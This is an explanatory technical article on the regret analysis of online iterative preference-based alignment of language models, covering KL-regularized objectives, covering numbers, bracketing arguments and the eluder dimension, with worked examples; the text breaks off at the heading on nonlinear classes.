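# Online iterative alignment from preference feedback: regret analyses and their covering-number assumptions

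## What is online iterative alignment, and what does regret measure?

Online iterative alignment trains a language model on judgements about its own responses. The model writes two responses to a prompt, a judge (a person, or another model standing in for one) picks the better one, and the developer adjusts the model to make responses like the preferred one more likely. The adjusted model then writes new responses, and the cycle repeats. This is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the family of methods used to train assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

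Theoretical work on this procedure has grown since 2023. Its main results are upper bounds on regret, the total amount by which the models used along the way fall short of the best one available. These bounds depend on assumptions about what the learner can represent. The central assumption is that the true pattern of preferences belongs to a known set of candidates, and that this set is finite or has a bounded covering number (roughly, a finite list of representatives comes close to every member).

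### One round of the loop

The theory treats a language model as a policy π, a rule that assigns a probability π(a|x) to each response a given a prompt x. Training starts from a reference policy π0, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning on example answers. One round goes as follows.

1. The learner draws a prompt x from a fixed distribution of prompts.
2. It samples two responses, a¹ and a².
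3. The judge returns a label y, equal to 1 if a¹ is better and 0 if a² is.
4. The learner adds the comparison to its data and refits its estimate of the judge's preferences on everything collected so far.
5. It computes a new policy from the new estimate.

In step 4, the learner refits by maximum likelihood, which means it picks the candidate in its class that gives the labels in the data the largest sum of log probabilities. A candidate that gave the actual winner an 80% chance scores log 0.8 = −0.22 on that comparison, and one that gave it 20% scores −1.61, so confident mistakes lower the sum sharply. For step 5, the analyses mostly assume that the learner can compute the new policy exactly, whereas in practice a gradient method approximates it.

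Algorithms differ in which policy generates the second response. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the current policy generates the first response and π0 generates the second. In the version analysed in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026), the current policy generates both. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses two policies: a main one, which is the learner's best guess, and an "enhancer", chosen so that its comparisons with the main one are informative. All three papers anchor every round to π0. Xiong and colleagues point out that anchoring each round to the previous round's policy would change the objective, because many small permitted steps would add up and the estimated reward would end up dominating.

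Updating a large model after every comparison is impractical, so Xiong and colleagues also describe a batch version, in which the learner fixes its pair of policies, collects m comparisons with them, and then refits. Most of the regret bounds concern the sequential version, which collects one comparison per round (m = 1). In practice, developers use much larger batches. Xiong and colleagues report that Anthropic and Meta repeated the cycle about weekly, and that Meta began its Llama 2 training with 1.5 million open-source comparisons, which it kept in the mixture throughout. A bound for large T (the number of rounds) and m = 1 therefore describes a schedule that developers of large models do not follow, though the two schedules can still be compared by their total number of comparisons.

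In offline training, by contrast, the developer collects comparisons once, typically between responses from π0, fits a reward to them and optimizes the policy against that reward. The fitted reward is reliable only for responses like those in the data, but optimization pushes the policy towards other kinds of responses, whose estimated reward can be high even though their true quality is low. In the online loop, the developer collects new labels on the current policy's responses and so has a chance to find and correct these errors.

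Some experimental evidence also favours online training. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model online for three rounds and measured how often GPT-4 preferred its answers to GPT-4's own on the AlpacaEval 2 prompts. The online model won 17.67% of the time, against 9.36% for an offline model trained with the same type of loss. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fresher judgements, because the online run also used more judgements per prompt, running a small tournament among four responses to find a strong second response.

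### Two models of what the judge prefers

The older and simpler assumption is the Bradley–Terry model. Each response has a hidden reward R(x,a), and the judge prefers a to b with probability

σ(R(x,a) − R(x,b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. The response with the higher reward has a 62% chance if the difference is 0.5, and a 73% chance if it is 1. Because these probabilities depend only on the difference, adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves them unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the reward.

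A hidden reward makes preferences transitive, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must usually beat C. A group's preferences need not be transitive. Suppose a third of the raters rank three answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, but a randomly chosen rater prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with probability 2/3, a cycle that no assignment of rewards can produce.

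The general preference model replaces the reward with a function P(x,a,b), the probability that a beats b. The only requirement is that P(x,a,b) + P(x,b,a) = 1, so Bradley–Terry is a special case.

It is harder to say how much the extra generality matters for language models. Ye and colleagues take the roughly 70% accuracy of Bradley–Terry models fitted to real data as a hint that the model fits poorly, though even a correct model would score no higher if raters disagreed with one another often enough. In a more informative test, they trained a Bradley–Terry reward model and a general preference model from the same 8-billion-parameter starting point on the same data. On a standard benchmark, the two scored about the same for chat and safety, but on reasoning the preference model scored 94.8 and the reward model 87.8. This gap does not demonstrate preference cycles, because the preference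 model takes both responses as input together and may just be better at detecting which one contains the error.

### The objective and the Gibbs policy

With a reward in hand, the obvious aim would be to make it as large as possible. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from π0, partly because the estimated reward is imperfect and partly because a model that always gives the one top-scoring answer is rarely what they want. The result is the KL-regularized objective:

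J(π) = expected reward under π − (1/η) · KL(π‖π0).

The KL divergence KL(π‖π0) is the average, over responses drawn from π, of log(π(a|x)/π0(a|x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The strength of the penalty is 1/η, so a larger η lets the policy move further from π0.

This objective has an exact solution, and the derivation takes only a few lines. Fix one prompt and leave it out of the notation. Define

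π_R(a) = π0(a) · exp(ηR(a)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π0(a) · exp(ηR(a)) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives R(a) = (1/η) · log(π_R(a)/π0(a)) + (1/η) · log Z. Now average this over responses from any policy π and subtract the penalty. The terms in π0 cancel, which leaves

J(π) = (1/η) · log Z − (1/η) · KL(π‖π_R).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π = π_R. So π_R, the Gibbs policy, is the unique maximizer, and the best achievable value is (1/η) · log Z. The Gibbs policy reweights the responses that π0 can produce, without removing any or adding new ones.

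Take three responses with rewards 1, 0.5 and 0, and a reference policy that happens to favour the worst of them. The Gibbs policy for three values of η is:

| Response | Reward | π0 | Gibbs, η = 0.5 | Gibbs, η = 2 | Gibbs, η = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.990 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.010 |
| C | 0 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.0001 |

For η = 2, the weights before normalization are 0.2 · e² = 1.478, 0.3 · e = 0.815 and 0.5, with sum Z = 2.793. The expected reward rises from 0.35 under π0 to 0.675. The KL divergence is 0.323, half of which is subtracted as a penalty, so the objective is 0.514. A policy that always answered A would get the full reward of 1, but its divergence from π0 is log 5 = 1.609, so its objective is 0.195, lower than the 0.35 for π0 itself.

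Papers differ on what η means. Xiong and colleagues use it as the penalty weight, so their Gibbs policy contains exp(R/η) and a large η keeps the policy close to the reference policy. Most later papers use 1/η as the weight, which reverses the effect of a large η. These include Wang, Hong and Wang's *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) and Lee, Hong and colleagues' *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026). A bound proportional to η in the second convention would be proportional to 1/η in the first. Ye and colleagues seem to use both, with 1/η as the penalty weight in their theorems and η = 0.1 as the "KL coefficient" in their experiments. From here on, 1/η is the penalty weight, whatever letter or convention the original paper uses, so a penalty weight of 0.1 means η = 10.

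### Three ways to measure the loss

Here π* is the Gibbs policy of the true reward, and π_t is the learner's policy in round t. The KL-regularized regret after T rounds is the sum of the gaps J(π*) − J(π_t). By the derivation above, each gap equals (1/η) · KL(π_t‖π*), averaged over prompts, an identity that Kang states explicitly. This regret therefore measures how far the learner's whole distribution over responses is from that of π*.

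In the example with η = 2, suppose the learner estimates the rewards as 0.5, 0.5 and 0, wrongly rating A no better than B. Its policy then has probabilities 0.29, 0.44 and 0.27, and the gap is 0.057. A learner that never corrected the mistake would lose that amount every round, so its regret would grow in proportion to T. If a regret bound grows more slowly than T, the average loss per round must shrink to zero, and the question is how fast.

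Xiong and colleagues also consider a version of regret that averages the gaps of the two policies that generate the responses. This is the fairer measure if real users see both responses. An enhancer that picks strange responses to gain information adds to regret under this definition but not under the first.

A second kind of regret leaves out the penalty and counts reward alone. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, compare the expected reward of each π_t with that of the policy in the class that earns the most. The two measures can disagree completely. Always answering A has zero regret on reward alone and a KL-regularized gap of 0.318 per round. For the Gibbs policy at η = 2 it is the other way round: its KL-regularized gap is zero, and it gives up 0.325 of reward in every round, for ever. If the benchmark is free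 to choose the best response every time, a learner with a fixed penalty cannot have slowly growing regret on reward alone, however well it learns. (Kang's own proposal, temperature-zero regret, scores only the response that the fitted reward ranks first.)

General preferences need a third measure, since without a reward there may be no best response to compare with. The usual solution is a game between two policies. The first tries to maximize, and the second to minimize,

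J(π¹,π²) = P(π¹ beats π²) − (1/η) · KL(π¹‖π0) + (1/η) · KL(π²‖π0).

The game penalizes each player for moving away from π0. It has exactly one Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player gains by deviating, and both players use the same policy in it. Since a policy beats itself half the time, the value of the game is 1/2. The equilibrium policy also has the Gibbs form, with a response's chance of beating that policy in place of the reward. Because this chance depends on the equilibrium policy, finding the policy requires solving an equation.

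The Nash gap of a learned policy is 1/2 minus its value against the opponent that does best against it, and regret is the sum of these gaps over the rounds. In the example with three groups of raters, if π0 chooses A, B and C with equal probability, it is also the equilibrium by symmetry. If a learner plays A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each, an opponent that always answers C wins 56.7% of the comparisons, because C usually beats A. With a negligible penalty, the gap is 0.067. At η = 2 it is 0.077, and almost all of that is the learner's own penalty for moving away from π0, since the opponent is now also penalized for moving away from π0 to exploit the learner.

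Ye and colleagues observe that when the penalty is negligible, a policy with Nash gap ε wins at least a fraction 1/2 − ε of its comparisons against any other policy. If the game uses the log-odds log(P/(1 − P)) in place of P and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the log-odds equal R(a) − R(b), and the game splits into two separate copies of the reward-based problem.

### From regret to a number of comparisons

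Developers mostly care about the final model rather than the intermediate ones, so a natural quantity is the sample complexity, the number of comparisons needed to obtain a policy within ε of the best. A regret bound easily gives a bound on sample complexity. If the gaps over T rounds sum to at most Reg(T), their average is at most Reg(T)/T, and at least one of the T policies has a gap no larger than the average. That policy is within ε of the best if T is large enough that Reg(T)/T ≤ ε.

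With one comparison per round, a bound of C√T gives C/√T ≤ ε once T is at least C²/ε². A bound of c·log T requires T/log T ≥ c/ε, which holds once T is around (c/ε) · log(c/ε). Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, state this second conversion as a lemma and use it to compare their results with earlier ones. Their algorithm for the single-prompt problem needs about 1/ε samples, up to logarithms. An earlier two-stage algorithm also reached that rate, but only under a strong assumption about coverage, meaning how well the policy that collects the data samples the responses other policies would give. The earlier algorithms in their comparison that don't make such an assumption need about 1/ε² samples. With both constants equal to 1, reaching ε = 0.01 takes 10,000 comparisons at the square-root rate and about 650 at the logarithmic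 rate. Reaching ε = 0.001 takes a million and about 9,100, respectively.

The constants are not equal to 1. In the bound of Zhao and colleagues, the constant c is proportional to η, so the advantage shrinks as the penalty weakens. The faster rate is for the regularized objective, and the advantage can disappear if the goal is high reward instead. To bring the best regularized policy within ε of the maximum reward, the penalty on the reward-maximizing policy, (1/η) · KL, has to be about ε or less, which means choosing η in proportion to 1/ε. A sample complexity of η/ε then becomes 1/ε² again.

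The learner also has to choose which of the T policies to use. A policy picked at random from the T rounds meets the bound on average. Ye and colleagues, who bound the sample complexity directly, prove that some round produces an ε-good policy and suggest finding it with a validation set. In their batch algorithm, the number of rounds depends on the complexity of the preference class and not on ε. The batch size grows as 1/ε², so the total number of samples does too, which is again the square-root rate.

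Converting a sample complexity bound into a regret bound is harder than the reverse. A learner could use all its samples on poor but informative responses and still return an excellent final policy, so it would have good sample complexity despite very high regret during training.

### Where the theory came from

The earliest precursor is the dueling bandit problem, which Yue and colleagues set out in 2012. A learner repeatedly picks two options from a fixed list, sees only which one wins, and tries to lose little while finding the best. From about 2020, other researchers extended the idea to preference-based reinforcement learning, first with a small number of states and later with general classes of reward functions. Nearly all of that work maximized reward with no penalty, so the optimal policy always picked the same response, which describes a language model poorly. Several later authors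 credit Xiong and colleagues with the first proven guarantees for the KL-regularized version, which they cast as a contextual bandit, where each prompt calls for one decision that doesn't affect the next prompt. For general preferences, Dudík and colleagues had already studied how to learn the equilibrium of the unpenalized game, round by round, for finitely many options. Munos and colleagues added the KL penalty to the game and worked on computing its equilibrium when the preference function is known. Ye and colleagues proved guarantees for the penalized game when the learner has to estimate the preference function from labels.

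## What does a bounded covering number assume, and what does it do in a proof?

If any pattern of preferences were possible, the learner could not use a comparison between two responses to predict preferences for any other pair. The regret analyses therefore fix a class of candidate functions in advance, either reward functions R(x,a) under the Bradley–Terry model or preference functions P(x,a,b) in the general case. They assume that this class contains the true function (realizability) and that it is finite or has a bounded covering number.

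### A finite class

Suppose the judge is indifferent between two responses, so the true probability P* is 0.5, and a wrong candidate puts it at 0.7. The wrong candidate may fit a few labels better by luck, but the probability that it fits 1,000 labels at least as well as the truth is below 6 in 10 billion. Even with a million candidates, each wrong by this much, the chance that any of them fits better than the truth is less than 0.06%. The number of comparisons needed to rule out N wrong candidates therefore grows only with the logarithm of N.

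In the general result, P̂ is the maximum-likelihood choice from a class of N preference functions after T comparisons. With probability at least 1 − δ, its total squared error on those comparisons, the sum of (P̂ − P*)², is at most 2·log(N/δ), however large T is. The proof has five steps.

1. Take any candidate P. For each label y, compute the ratio P(y)/P*(y) of the probabilities that P and P* gave to it. When y really comes from P*, the average of the square root of this ratio is 1 − H², where H is the Hellinger distance between the two predictions. For a label with two values, H² is at least half of (P − P*)².
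2. Since 1 − H² ≤ exp(−H²), the product of these square roots over all comparisons, multiplied by exp(ΣH²), has an average of at most 1.
3. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with an average of at most 1 reaches N/δ with probability at most δ/N.
4. The chance that this happens for at least one of the N candidates is at most the sum of the individual chances, which is δ. This is the union bound. Outside that unlucky event, every candidate satisfies ½·log(likelihood ratio of P to P*) + ΣH² ≤ log(N/δ).
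5. P̂ fits the data at least as well as P*, because P* was also available to choose. Its log likelihood ratio is therefore at least zero, so ΣH² ≤ log(N/δ), and the total squared error is at most twice that.

Ye and colleagues prove the result for general preferences in essentially this way. Their bound omits the factor of 2 because one line of the proof is missing the square root, but the order is right.

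With a million candidates and δ = 0.05, the bound is 33.6. The typical (root-mean-square) error in a predicted probability is then at most 0.058 after 10,000 comparisons and 0.006 after a million. Increasing the number of candidates to a trillion raises the bound only to 61.3.

Step 2 also works when the learner chooses its pairs based on earlier labels, as an online loop requires, because each average can be taken conditionally on everything that came before. The loop also needs the bound to hold after every round, not just at the end. Ye and colleagues get this from a further union bound over rounds, which puts a T inside the logarithm. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) avoids the extra term by using a version of steps 2 and 3 that holds for all rounds at once.

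The proof uses realizability only at step 5, but the result depends on it. Suppose the judge is always indifferent, so the true preference probability is 0.5, and the class contains just two functions, which always predict 0.4 and 0.6 respectively. Whichever function the learner picks, each comparison adds 0.01 to the total squared error. The bound for N = 2 is 7.4, and the error passes it after about 740 comparisons. More data cannot help because the class contains no better function.

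### From a finite class to a net

Reward models have continuous parameters, so their classes are infinite, and so is log(N/δ). But many of the functions in a class are nearly identical. An ε-net is a finite set of functions such that every function in the class is within ε of one of them, and the covering number N(ε) is the size of the smallest ε-net. Here ε is the maximum distance to the net, not the target accuracy of the final policy. Zhao and colleagues measure distance in the supremum norm, so two functions are within ε if |R(x,a) − R′(x,a)| ≤ ε for every prompt and every response.

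For example, let R(x,a) = θ·φ(x,a), where φ is a known feature with values between −1 and 1 and θ is an unknown number between 0 and 1. This class is infinite, but the 500 functions with θ = 0.001, 0.003, 0.005, …, 0.999 form a net of width 0.001.

The supremum norm is strict because it requires the approximation to be close even on responses that no model would write. A bound on the average error over a fixed distribution of responses would be easier to satisfy, but the distribution changes whenever the learner updates its policy, and the approximation has to hold on whatever responses the learner samples.

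For Bradley–Terry rewards, the replacement of N by N(ε) goes as follows.

1. Apply the finite-class argument to the N(ε) functions in the net. Each of them satisfies ½·log(likelihood ratio) + ΣH² ≤ log(N(ε)/δ).
2. The fitted reward R̂ is usually not in the net, so let R′ be its nearest neighbour there. The two rewards differ by at most ε on each response, so the reward difference between two responses changes by at most 2ε.
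3. The log-likelihood of a label is log σ(z), where z is the reward of the winner minus the reward of the loser. The slope of log σ(z) is 1 − σ(z), which always lies between 0 and 1. The log-likelihood therefore changes by no more than z does, which is what it means for the loss to be Lipschitz with constant 1. Replacing R̂ by R′ costs at most 2ε per comparison and 2εT in total.
4. Since R̂ fits at least as well as the true reward, the log likelihood ratio of R′ is at least −2εT. This gives ΣH² ≤ log(N(ε)/δ) + εT for R′.
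5. Going back from R′ to R̂ changes each predicted probability by at most ε/2, because the slope of σ is never more than 1/4. The total squared error of R̂ is then at most 4·log(N(ε)/δ) + 4εT + ε²T/2.

With ε = 1/T, the last two terms add up to little more than 4, so the infinite class behaves like a finite one with N(1/T) members. A much wider net would make the result too weak to be useful, because at T = 1 million, a width of 0.01 adds 40,000. Zhao and colleagues set the width in proportion to the accuracy they want from the final policy. Their sample size is inversely proportional to that accuracy, so the width is again of order 1/T, up to other factors.

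The true reward has to belong to the class, but it doesn't have to be in the net. The learner fits over the whole class, and only the proof uses the net.

The policy depends on rewards, so the proof still has to convert errors in probabilities into errors in rewards. Zhao and colleagues bound the total squared error in reward differences by a quantity of order e^B·(log(N(ε)/δ) + εT), where B is the range of the rewards. The exponential appears because σ is nearly flat at large reward differences, so a small error in probability can correspond to a large error in reward. One line of their proof uses the slope of σ where it should use the square of the slope, and correcting it would give e^(2B). Comparing the rewards directly with the Hellinger distance restores the order e^B. The reward estimate can still be off by an amount b(x) that is the same for every response to a prompt x, but this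 shift doesn't change the Gibbs policy.

So far the error covers only pairs that the judge has already labelled. To bound the error on new responses from the same policy, Zhao and colleagues use the net again, with a union bound over pairs of functions in it. In the version for direct ratings, the average squared difference between two reward functions under a policy is at most twice their average squared difference on n samples from that policy, plus terms of order B²·log(N(ε)/δ)/n and εB. Their algorithm collects data in two stages, first from π0 and then from a single intermediate policy. The result applies to each stage because the policy is fixed within it.

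### How large the logarithm gets

Xiong and colleagues' main assumption is that the reward is linear, R(x,a) = ⟨θ, φ(x,a)⟩, where φ(x,a) is a known vector of d features with length at most 1, and θ is an unknown vector with length at most B. They don't mention covering numbers in this assumption, but it implies a bound on the covering number. Moving θ by a distance ε changes no reward by more than ε, so a net for the ball of possible vectors θ is also a net for the reward functions.

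To count the members of such a net, pick points in the ball one after another, each more than ε away from all the earlier ones, until no more will fit. Every point of the ball is then within ε of a chosen point. Smaller balls of radius ε/2 around the chosen points don't overlap, and they all lie inside a ball of radius B + ε/2. Comparing volumes shows that there are at most (1 + 2B/ε)^d of them, and therefore

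log N(ε) ≤ d · log(1 + 2B/ε).

For d = 100, B = 1 and ε = 0.001, the right-hand side is 100 · log(2001), or about 760. This bounds the size of the net by about 10^330 functions, which is not a problem because the proof uses only the logarithm of the size. Making the net a thousand times finer adds only about 690 to the logarithm.

The bound is useful only with a lot of data. Each squared error between two probabilities is at most 1, so the total is at most T, and a bound larger than T is useless. With the constants derived above and δ = 0.05, the bound on the total squared error is about 3,060 at T = 1,000, which is too large to be useful. At T = 100,000 it is about 4,900, which allows a typical error of 0.22. At T = 10 million it is about 6,740, which allows a typical error of 0.026. A sharper proof would improve the constants, but a hundred unknown features would still require many more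 than a hundred comparisons.

Training a language model changes its features as well as its final linear layer, so the linear assumption fits only a reward model with frozen features. A similar count works for a full neural network if its weights and inputs are bounded. Suppose the network has p weights between −W and W, and that changing every weight by at most s changes the output by at most L·s. A grid over the weights then bounds log N(ε) by about p · log(LW/ε). The sensitivity L can grow exponentially with the number of layers, since later layers can amplify a change in earlier ones. But L is inside the logarithm, so each extra layer increases the bound only by an amount proportional to p.

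Having finitely many weights does not by itself guarantee a finite covering number. The functions sin(θx) for x between 0 and 1 have a single parameter, but if θ can be arbitrarily large, the class has no finite net of width below 1/2. Repeatedly doubling θ from π gives an infinite sequence of functions, any two of which differ by at least 1 at some x.

Finiteness, on the other hand, is easy to satisfy. A network with p weights, each stored in 16 bits, can represent at most 2^(16p) functions, so its class is finite, with log N ≤ 11.1p. But the size of the logarithm matters, and for models with billions of weights this bound is in the tens of billions. The relevant class is that of the judge's preferences, however, and it may be much simpler than the model that writes the responses. Xiong and colleagues see a hint of this in concurrent work by Hoang Tran, where a preference model with only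 0.4 billion parameters was enough to train a model that led the AlpacaEval ranking. That is a single case, and it doesn't measure the complexity of human preferences.

"Bounded covering number" also has to mean that log N(ε) grows slowly as ε shrinks, not just that N(ε) is finite for each ε. For example, N(ε) is always finite for reward functions of one variable between 0 and 1 that have bounded values and slope at most 1, but log N(ε) grows like 1/ε. At ε = 1/T, log N(ε) would be of order T, and the bound would be useless. The best tradeoff between log N(ε) and εT is at ε of about 1/√T, which gives a total squared error of order √T instead of the logarithmic growth of the linear case.

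The same example separates covering numbers from compactness. A class is compact in the supremum norm if it has a finite net of every width and also contains the limits of all its convergent sequences. Compactness thus guarantees that N(ε) is finite, but says nothing about how fast it grows as ε shrinks. (Kang's result on bounded regret includes a compactness condition.)

Zhao and colleagues prove that, for some classes, no algorithm can avoid the logarithm that the union bound introduces. Their example has M equally likely prompts, each with two possible responses, one with a small reward c and the other with zero reward. Each candidate specifies the better response for every prompt, so there are 2^M candidates and log N = M · log 2. A comparison on one prompt gives no information about the others, so the learner must find the better response for each prompt separately. To come within a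 small gap g of the best regularized value, it needs at least about η·log N/g comparisons, or log N/g² if that is smaller.

This lower bound applies to the hardest classes of a given size, and other classes of that size can be far easier to learn. For example, a class may contain a huge number of candidate reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt. These all have the same Gibbs policy, so the learner needs no comparisons.

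### Which papers assume which class

All the analyses in the table assume realizability, but they limit the size of the function class in different ways. In their work on greedy sampling, Wu and colleagues assume a finite class "for clarity of presentation" and refer to Zhao and colleagues (2024) for infinite classes. Ye and colleagues describe the extension to infinite classes as standard. In *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025) study labels that a random mechanism sometimes flips to protect the raters' privacy. They define nets as Zhao and colleagues do and use them in their offline theorem, but they state their online regret bound in terms of the number of functions in the class.

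| Paper | Preference model | Assumed class | How its size enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | Bradley–Terry | Linear in d known features, bounded parameters | Through the dimension d |
| Ye and colleagues | General | Finite | log N |
| Wu and colleagues (greedy sampling) | General and Bradley–Terry | Finite | log(NT/δ) |
| Zhao and colleagues (2024) | Bradley–Terry, also direct ratings | Bounded rewards, finite supremum-norm nets | log(N(ε)/δ) |
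| Wu and colleagues (privacy) | Bradley–Terry with noisy labels | Bounded rewards | Offline: log(N(ε)/δ)/n + ε; online: log(NT) |

### Is the extension to infinite classes really standard?

A bounded covering number is enough for bounded Bradley–Terry rewards, as the derivation above shows. For general preferences, the same proof breaks down at the Lipschitz step, because the log-likelihood of a label is log P, whose slope, 1/P, grows without bound as P approaches zero. Suppose two preference functions agree everywhere except on one pair of responses, where one gives the first response a 0.001 chance of winning and the other gives it no chance. The functions are within 0.001 of each other, but if the judge picks that response even once, the log-likelihood of that label is −6.9 under one and minus infinity under the other. A function that fits the data well can therefore have a nearest neighbour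 in the net that gives the data zero probability.

Bradley–Terry rewards avoid this problem because log σ(z) never has a slope above 1. If the rewards also lie between 0 and 1, every preference probability lies between 0.27 and 0.73, well away from 0, where the logarithm is steep. The argument that Wu and colleagues cite from Zhao and colleagues relies on the Bradley–Terry form, so it doesn't apply to general preferences as it stands.

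One fix is to assume that every candidate gives every label a probability of at least some floor p_min. The slope is then at most 1/p_min, and a net of width p_min/T is fine enough. When log N(ε) grows like d·log(1/ε), the floor adds only about d·log(1/p_min) to log N. A floor is plausible for human raters, who make mistakes and disagree. It is less plausible for a judge that checks the answer to an arithmetic problem, since it may prefer the correct response almost every time.

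The other repair uses brackets and needs no floor. A bracket is a pair of functions, one lower and one upper, and contains every function between them. The bracketing number is the number of brackets of a given width needed to contain the whole class. In the proof, the upper function of the bracket around P̂ replaces P̂'s nearest neighbour. It gives every observed label at least as much probability as P̂ does, so it fits at least as well, and tiny probabilities are no longer a problem.

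The upper function isn't quite a probability. If P′ is the nearest member of an ε-net and the upper function gives each label ε more than P′ does, its values for the two possible labels add up to 1 + 2ε. The excess adds at most ε per comparison to the bound on ΣH². Repeating the earlier steps gives a total squared error of at most 4·log(N(ε)/δ) + 4εT + 8ε²T. At ε = 1/T, this bound is almost the same as the Bradley–Terry result.

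A net in the supremum norm supplies these brackets, because if P̂ is within ε of P′ everywhere, it lies between P′ − ε and P′ + ε. Ye and colleagues and Wu and colleagues are therefore right that their estimation bounds extend to infinite classes with small covering numbers, although the proof needs an extra idea. Under a weaker distance, such as an average over responses, two functions can be close but still differ greatly on rare responses, so a class can need many more brackets than net points.

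Even with this repair, a small covering number does not control what happens as the learner keeps changing its policy. In the batch theorem of Ye and colleagues, log N helps set the number of comparisons per batch, but the number of rounds depends on a version of the eluder dimension, which measures how often a learner that fits all its earlier data can still mispredict new data. For example, a class of a million reward functions, each rewarding a different single response, has a log N of only 13.8, but a learner that has tried a thousand of those responses without finding the reward has ruled out only a thousand of the functions.

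## Why is a small reward class not enough when the learner chooses its own data?

A small reward class limits the in-sample error, which is the squared error on comparisons the judge has already labelled. Regret depends on the out-of-sample error, which is the error on responses the next policy will produce. If every round drew responses from the same distribution, the two errors would be about equal on average. In online alignment, however, the learner's overestimates push the next policy towards responses that may be rare in the data so far.

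### The uncertainty ratio and the eluder dimension

To connect the two errors, take two candidate rewards R1 and R2, and let Δ be their disagreement about the reward difference between responses a and b:

Δ(x,a,b) = [R1(x,a) − R1(x,b)] − [R2(x,a) − R2(x,b)].

The uncertainty ratio of a new pair in round t is

U_t(x,a,b) = max over R1, R2 of |Δ(x,a,b)| / √(λ + sum of Δ² over the earlier pairs),

where λ is a positive constant that keeps the denominator away from zero. The ratio is large if two candidates agree on all the earlier pairs but disagree on the new one. For general preferences, Δ is simply the difference between two candidate preference functions.

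Now let R1 be the current estimate and R2 the true reward. The squared error on the new pair is then at most U_t² times (λ + in-sample error). If the in-sample error never exceeds β, and λ + β is at least as large as any single squared error, the total over T rounds is at most (λ + β)·d, where

d = the largest possible sum of min{1, U_t²} over any sequence of T pairs.

This d is the eluder dimension. Since β is of order log N, the squared out-of-sample errors add up to order d·log N. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the errors themselves then add up to at most about √(T·d·log N).

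Russo and Van Roy (2013), in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*, introduced the idea for learners that observe rewards directly. Their version is the length of the longest sequence of poorly understood options that an "eluder" could present to the learner. An option counts as poorly understood if some two functions in the class nearly agree on all the earlier options but differ by more than ε on this one. Later papers replaced this length with the sum of squares above. Russo and Van Roy's regret bound also has the form √(T·d·log N), up to constants and logarithms, so both d and log N must be small for the bound to be small.

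### An example with 1,024 candidates

A smaller version of the earlier example shows how the sum builds up. Suppose a prompt has 1,025 possible responses, one of which is a stock answer known to earn nothing. Each of 1,024 candidate rewards gives 1 to a different one of the remaining responses and 0 to everything else, so log N is only 6.9.

With λ = 1, the learner compares the untried responses with the stock answer one at a time. Each time, the candidate that rewards the new response and a candidate that rewards some other untried response agree on every earlier comparison but differ by 1 on the new one, so U_t = 1. This can happen 1,023 times, until only one response is left, so the eluder dimension is at least 1,023. Real labels also make each comparison less conclusive, because under the Bradley–Terry model the rewarded response beats the stock answer only 73% of the time.

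Russo and Van Roy use nearly the same example to distinguish prediction from search. If someone else draws the responses at random and the learner only has to predict their rewards, always predicting 0 is right for all but one response in a thousand. Finding that one response, however, takes hundreds of tries. This class is also about as bad as any class of its size can be. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (Li, Foster and colleagues, 2021) shows that the count cannot exceed N − 1 if one of the two functions is always the true one, and this class reaches that limit.

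The learner's regret depends on the KL penalty. Suppose π0 is uniform and the learner's estimate rewards the wrong response. At η = 2, the Gibbs policy gives that response a probability of 0.7%, and the regret for the round is 0.006. At η = 10, the probability is 96% and the regret is 0.96. The eluder dimension is the same for both values of η, because it depends on the reward class, not on the policies the penalty allows.

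### Linear rewards and the elliptical potential lemma

When rewards are linear in d known features, each comparison also gives information about other responses. Write z = φ(x,a) − φ(x,b) for the feature difference of a pair, and let Σ_t be λ times the identity matrix plus the sum of zzᵀ over the earlier pairs. Xiong and colleagues show with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality that the uncertainty ratio is at most √(zᵀΣ_t⁻¹z). (Their λ multiplies the squared distance between the two parameter vectors, which only rescales it.)

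With a single feature, z = 1 in every round and λ = 1, the squared ratio in round t is 1/t. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows like log T. With d features at right angles to one another, each contributes a sum of this kind, for a total of about d·log(T/d). The elliptical potential lemma shows that no other sequence of pairs can do much worse:

1. Let u_t = z_tᵀΣ_t⁻¹z_t. Adding the new pair to the data multiplies the determinant of Σ_t by exactly 1 + u_t.
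2. The sum of log(1 + u_t) is therefore the logarithm of the final determinant divided by the initial one, λ^d.
3. Feature vectors have length at most 1, so z has length at most 2, and the eigenvalues of the final matrix add up to at most λd + 4T. Their product, the determinant, is largest when they are all equal, so it is at most (λ + 4T/d)^d.
4. Since min{1,u} ≤ 2·log(1 + u), the sum of min{1,u_t} is at most 2d·log(1 + 4T/(λd)).

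For d = 100 and λ = 1, this is about 1,660 at T = 100,000 and 2,580 at T = 10 million. A net for such a class can need as many as 10^330 functions, but the class's eluder dimension is not much larger than that of the 1,024 candidates.

Xiong and colleagues quote the lemma in a form that limits how many times the ratio can be large. For vectors of length at most 1 and λ = 1, the ratio exceeds 0.5 at most about 23d times, however long training continues.

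### Nonlinear classes

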